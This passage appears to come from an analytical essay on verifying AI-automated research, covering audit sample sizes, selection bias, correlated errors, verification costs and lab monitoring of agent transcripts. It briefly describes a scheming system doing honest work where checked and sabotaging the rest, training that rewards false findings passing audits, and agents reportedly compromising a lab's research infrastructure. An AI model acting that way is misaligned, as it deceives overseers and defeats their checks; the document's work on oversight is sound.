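findings chosen at random. For a rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this is $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0009$, or about 384. When the total number of findings is small, they need slightly fewer.

| Findings produced | Findings to check | Share checked |
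|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 370 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 383 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 384 | 0.04% |

Thirty hours is long enough to rerun an analysis. If each check takes that long, 384 checks take about 11,500 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one person. A large company could easily pay for that. Checking every one of 100,000 findings would take about 1,800 years of work.

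The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If auditors catch only half of the errors, a system with a 10% error rate will appear to have a 5% rate, and a bigger sample won't fix that. Auditors can estimate how much they miss by planting known errors in the sample, as several of the tests of AI reviewers did. They also need a separate sample for each type of research whose error rate they want to know. They need a new audit whenever a new model takes over the work, which could be every few months at the pace of recent releases.

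Rare but grave errors are much harder to rule out with an audit. If auditors check 384 findings and find no grave errors, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.8%. There could still be nearly 80 grave errors among 10,000 findings, or nearly 800 among 100,000. As output grows, an audit of the same size measures the rate just as precisely, but the same rate produces more grave errors.

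If what matters is the number of grave errors, the audit has to grow with output. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than ten, auditors have to check about 26% of all findings, whether there are 10,000 findings or a million. To be equally confident that there are none, they have to check 95%.

### Findings that use happens to test

People don't choose which findings to use at random, so the share that fail in use is not a reliable estimate of the system's error rate.

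Suppose that 800 of a system's 1,000 findings are easy to test in use, and 5% of them are false. The other 200 are hard to test, and 30% of them are false, perhaps because the system got less feedback on such questions in training. Overall, 100 findings are false, or 10%. Use tests 40% of the easy findings and 2% of the hard ones, which gives about 17 failures in 324 tests. The system therefore appears to have an error rate of about 5%, when the true rate is 10%. If output and use both grew tenfold, there would be 3,240 tests and the estimate would still be about 5%, but its smaller margin of error would make people more confident in the wrong number.

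The bias can also go the other way. Critics tend to pick findings that look suspicious or have become famous, so the failures they report could make a system look worse than it is.

Coding benchmarks show how long people can use something without noticing its faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks with tests that decide whether a model has solved them. AI companies used it widely from August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported that some of the tests were flawed and that material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, after a detailed audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

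When a model fails a broken task, it looks the same as a model that isn't good enough, so everyday use gives little sign that the task is broken. Odd scores may have raised the first suspicions, but somebody still had to go through the tasks. OpenAI uses such scores in decisions about safety, so the consequences go beyond model rankings.

### Which research can people judge by its results?

Optimists think practical feedback is enough for most research. A faulty chip design fails in testing, and a bad idea for training a model shows up as a worse model. Companies lose money on such failures, so they have good reason to find the cause.

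Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, supports part of this view. Alignment research is about making AI systems behave as people intend, and Carlsmith asks which parts of it AI could take over safely. The answer depends on how people evaluate the work:

- In "number-go-up" research, they look at whether a clear measure improved. Much of the work on making models more capable is like this.
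- In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they need more judgment, but experiments and mathematics limit how far they can go wrong.
- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, because no test is available when they have to decide.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. Researchers can run experiments on AI models in hours and look inside them far more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of work, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing it to AI. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong, Carlsmith also agreed that companies will want AI to be good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs it.

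Some alignment research is conceptual, including much of the work on safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A company can try again if a faulty idea spoils a training run, but it might not get a second chance if a faulty safety case leads it to deploy a dangerous system. When each result takes years, waiting for results also yields few data points to learn from.

Carlsmith's best argument for trusting a system beyond what people can test relies on generalization. Suppose people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train a model on level one and see how it does on level two, which gives them some idea of how it would do on level three. Similarly, a good record on findings that people can test might justify trusting a system on findings that they can't.

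This would solve the biased sample problem if error rates changed gradually between the two. In the example above they didn't, and nobody could have known that from the easy findings alone. Carlsmith adds that the method fails for a scheming system, meaning one that deceives people to gain power. Such a system could do honest work wherever people can check it and sabotage the rest.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no system intends any harm. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the real situation.

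Bowkis and colleagues also point out that the research agents' errors are likely to be correlated, because the agents share weights and methods. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten use the same test of honesty, and that test has a 10% chance of measuring the wrong thing, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. *Automation collapse*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests looking for ways to automate less of the work and have humans design more of its structure, so that the work is easier to analyse.

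Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about the economy as a whole. They argue that as AI does more of the work, the main limit on growth becomes people's capacity to verify it. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

$$c_H = \frac{w \times t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the value of an expert's time, $t$ is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and $S$ is the expert's experience. Computing power makes AI work cheaper but doesn't make the truth about a thirty-year forecast arrive any sooner. If verification costs more than a firm is willing to spend, and nobody makes the firm pay for the harm that errors cause, the firm gains by using the work unverified.

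Taken literally, the formula implies that verifying a result that takes a year to confirm costs about 30 million times as much as verifying one that takes a second. Catalini and colleagues justify this by counting both the time spent checking and the time during which the expert is liable for an undetected error, but the formula is still better for ranking tasks than for measuring costs. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, which AI is taking over.

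Some evidence suggests that verification is already becoming a bottleneck. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who said AI saves them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a constraint at Anthropic.

These views are closer than they look. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI to find proofs or predict how proteins fold, because the answers are easy to verify, and Carlsmith accepts that people can't judge some research by its results. They mostly disagree about how much research can be judged that way, which nobody seems to have measured. Practical feedback is probably enough for most of the engineering that makes models more capable, but it is least adequate for judging whether those models are safe.

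### Research inside the laboratories

AI systems already do much of the research at the companies that build them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the share was below 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

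The 26% figure itself comes from work that people would find hard to check. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how they were done, and had a separate Claude model grade how much of each was automated. An outsider could audit the figure by regrading a few hundred tasks, but only with access to the records.

OpenAI's figures measure how often its agents succeed, not how involved they are in research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

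OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), shows how easily such rates can suffer from the selection problem. It counted success only on tasks with a known outcome. If, for example, 60% of tasks had a known outcome and the agents succeeded at half of those, the true success rate for all tasks could be anything from 30% to 70%. The tasks with uncertain outcomes may well be the ones where errors are hardest to see.

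The September report also shows how little time people have for checking. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If its researchers had done nothing but check that work, they would have had about 2.6 hours for each agent day. Running time isn't the same as output, since an agent can spend hours on something useless, but researchers also have other work, which leaves them less time to check.

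At Anthropic, according to 凤凰网, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. This is a sensible way to catch dangerous behaviour, but it can't show how often the research itself is wrong, because the monitors check for something else and the 50 transcripts aren't a random sample. If people instead reviewed 50 randomly chosen results a week, they would finish 384 in under eight weeks, assuming a result takes no longer to review than a transcript.

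Internal research also has few outside readers. Nobody can comment on it on PubPeer or try to replicate it, and the colleagues who use it often share its assumptions. This matters less for work on capabilities, since colleagues may try a new training method within days and drop it if it fails. A conclusion that a model is safe doesn't get that test. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like the ones above. Checking a random sample of the company's research findings would be a useful addition.

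### How much the remedies would help

We can use the invented example to compare some remedies. Suppose there are now 10,000 findings, of which 1,000 are false, and the percentages for later use are the same as before. Suppose also that any deliberate check catches half of the errors.

| | Deliberate checks | False findings exposed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Later use alone | 0 | 30 |
| With a random audit | 384 | 49 |
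| With records that raise the share of failures traced from 50% to 90% | 0 | 54 |
| With a check before each finding's first use | 2,000 | 115 |

A random audit corrects few errors, but it is the only one of these measures that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, provided auditors know how many errors they miss. Catalini and colleagues think sampling is unavoidable because human checking can't grow as fast as AI output. Someone other than the developer should choose the sample from all the system's findings, including internal ones.

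As output grows, a fixed number of audits becomes a weaker incentive, even though it works almost as well as a measurement. Suppose training gives a system one point for each false finding that passes as true and takes points away when an auditor catches one. With 384 audits among 10,000 findings, the system stops gaining from false findings only if the penalty is more than about 51 points. With the same number of audits among 100,000 findings, the penalty has to be about 520 points. Such rare and heavy penalties would also make training erratic.

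Checking before reliance exposes the most errors of any approach in the table, and it exposes 100 of the 115 before anyone has used them. It takes 2,000 checks, but that number grows with how many findings people use, not how many the system produces. People can reduce it further by starting with the findings that a safety decision depends on. Part of the work now takes little effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. But rerunning the code can't detect bad data, and it can't test a conceptual argument that has no code.

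Records help people trace a failure to its source. If a project relies on thirty findings and fails, its members may not know which finding to check first. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of how its claims, evidence and assumptions support one another. When an assumption turns out to be false, readers can follow the links to every claim that depends on it. Blueprints take authors extra work, but only once per paper. Catalini and colleagues suggest tamper-proof logs of the models, tools and data behind a result. A result can still be false when its log is complete, and records don't help with errors that never cause a visible failure.

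Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies in September to slow down voluntarily and also called for mandatory safety rules. Slower release gives errors more time to come to light, but waiting does little by itself if they surface slowly. If later use exposes 2% of false findings a year, a six-month delay exposes about 1% of them. In the same six months, fourteen people could complete a 384-finding audit at thirty hours per check.

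The effect of a slowdown also depends on what a company slows down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some of its training for two weeks. In August it further restricted one model, Astra. According to OpenAI, its computing power for training models of that class fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If delaying a release has the same effect, the company's agents will keep producing findings during the delay, and people will have more to check when it ends than when it began.
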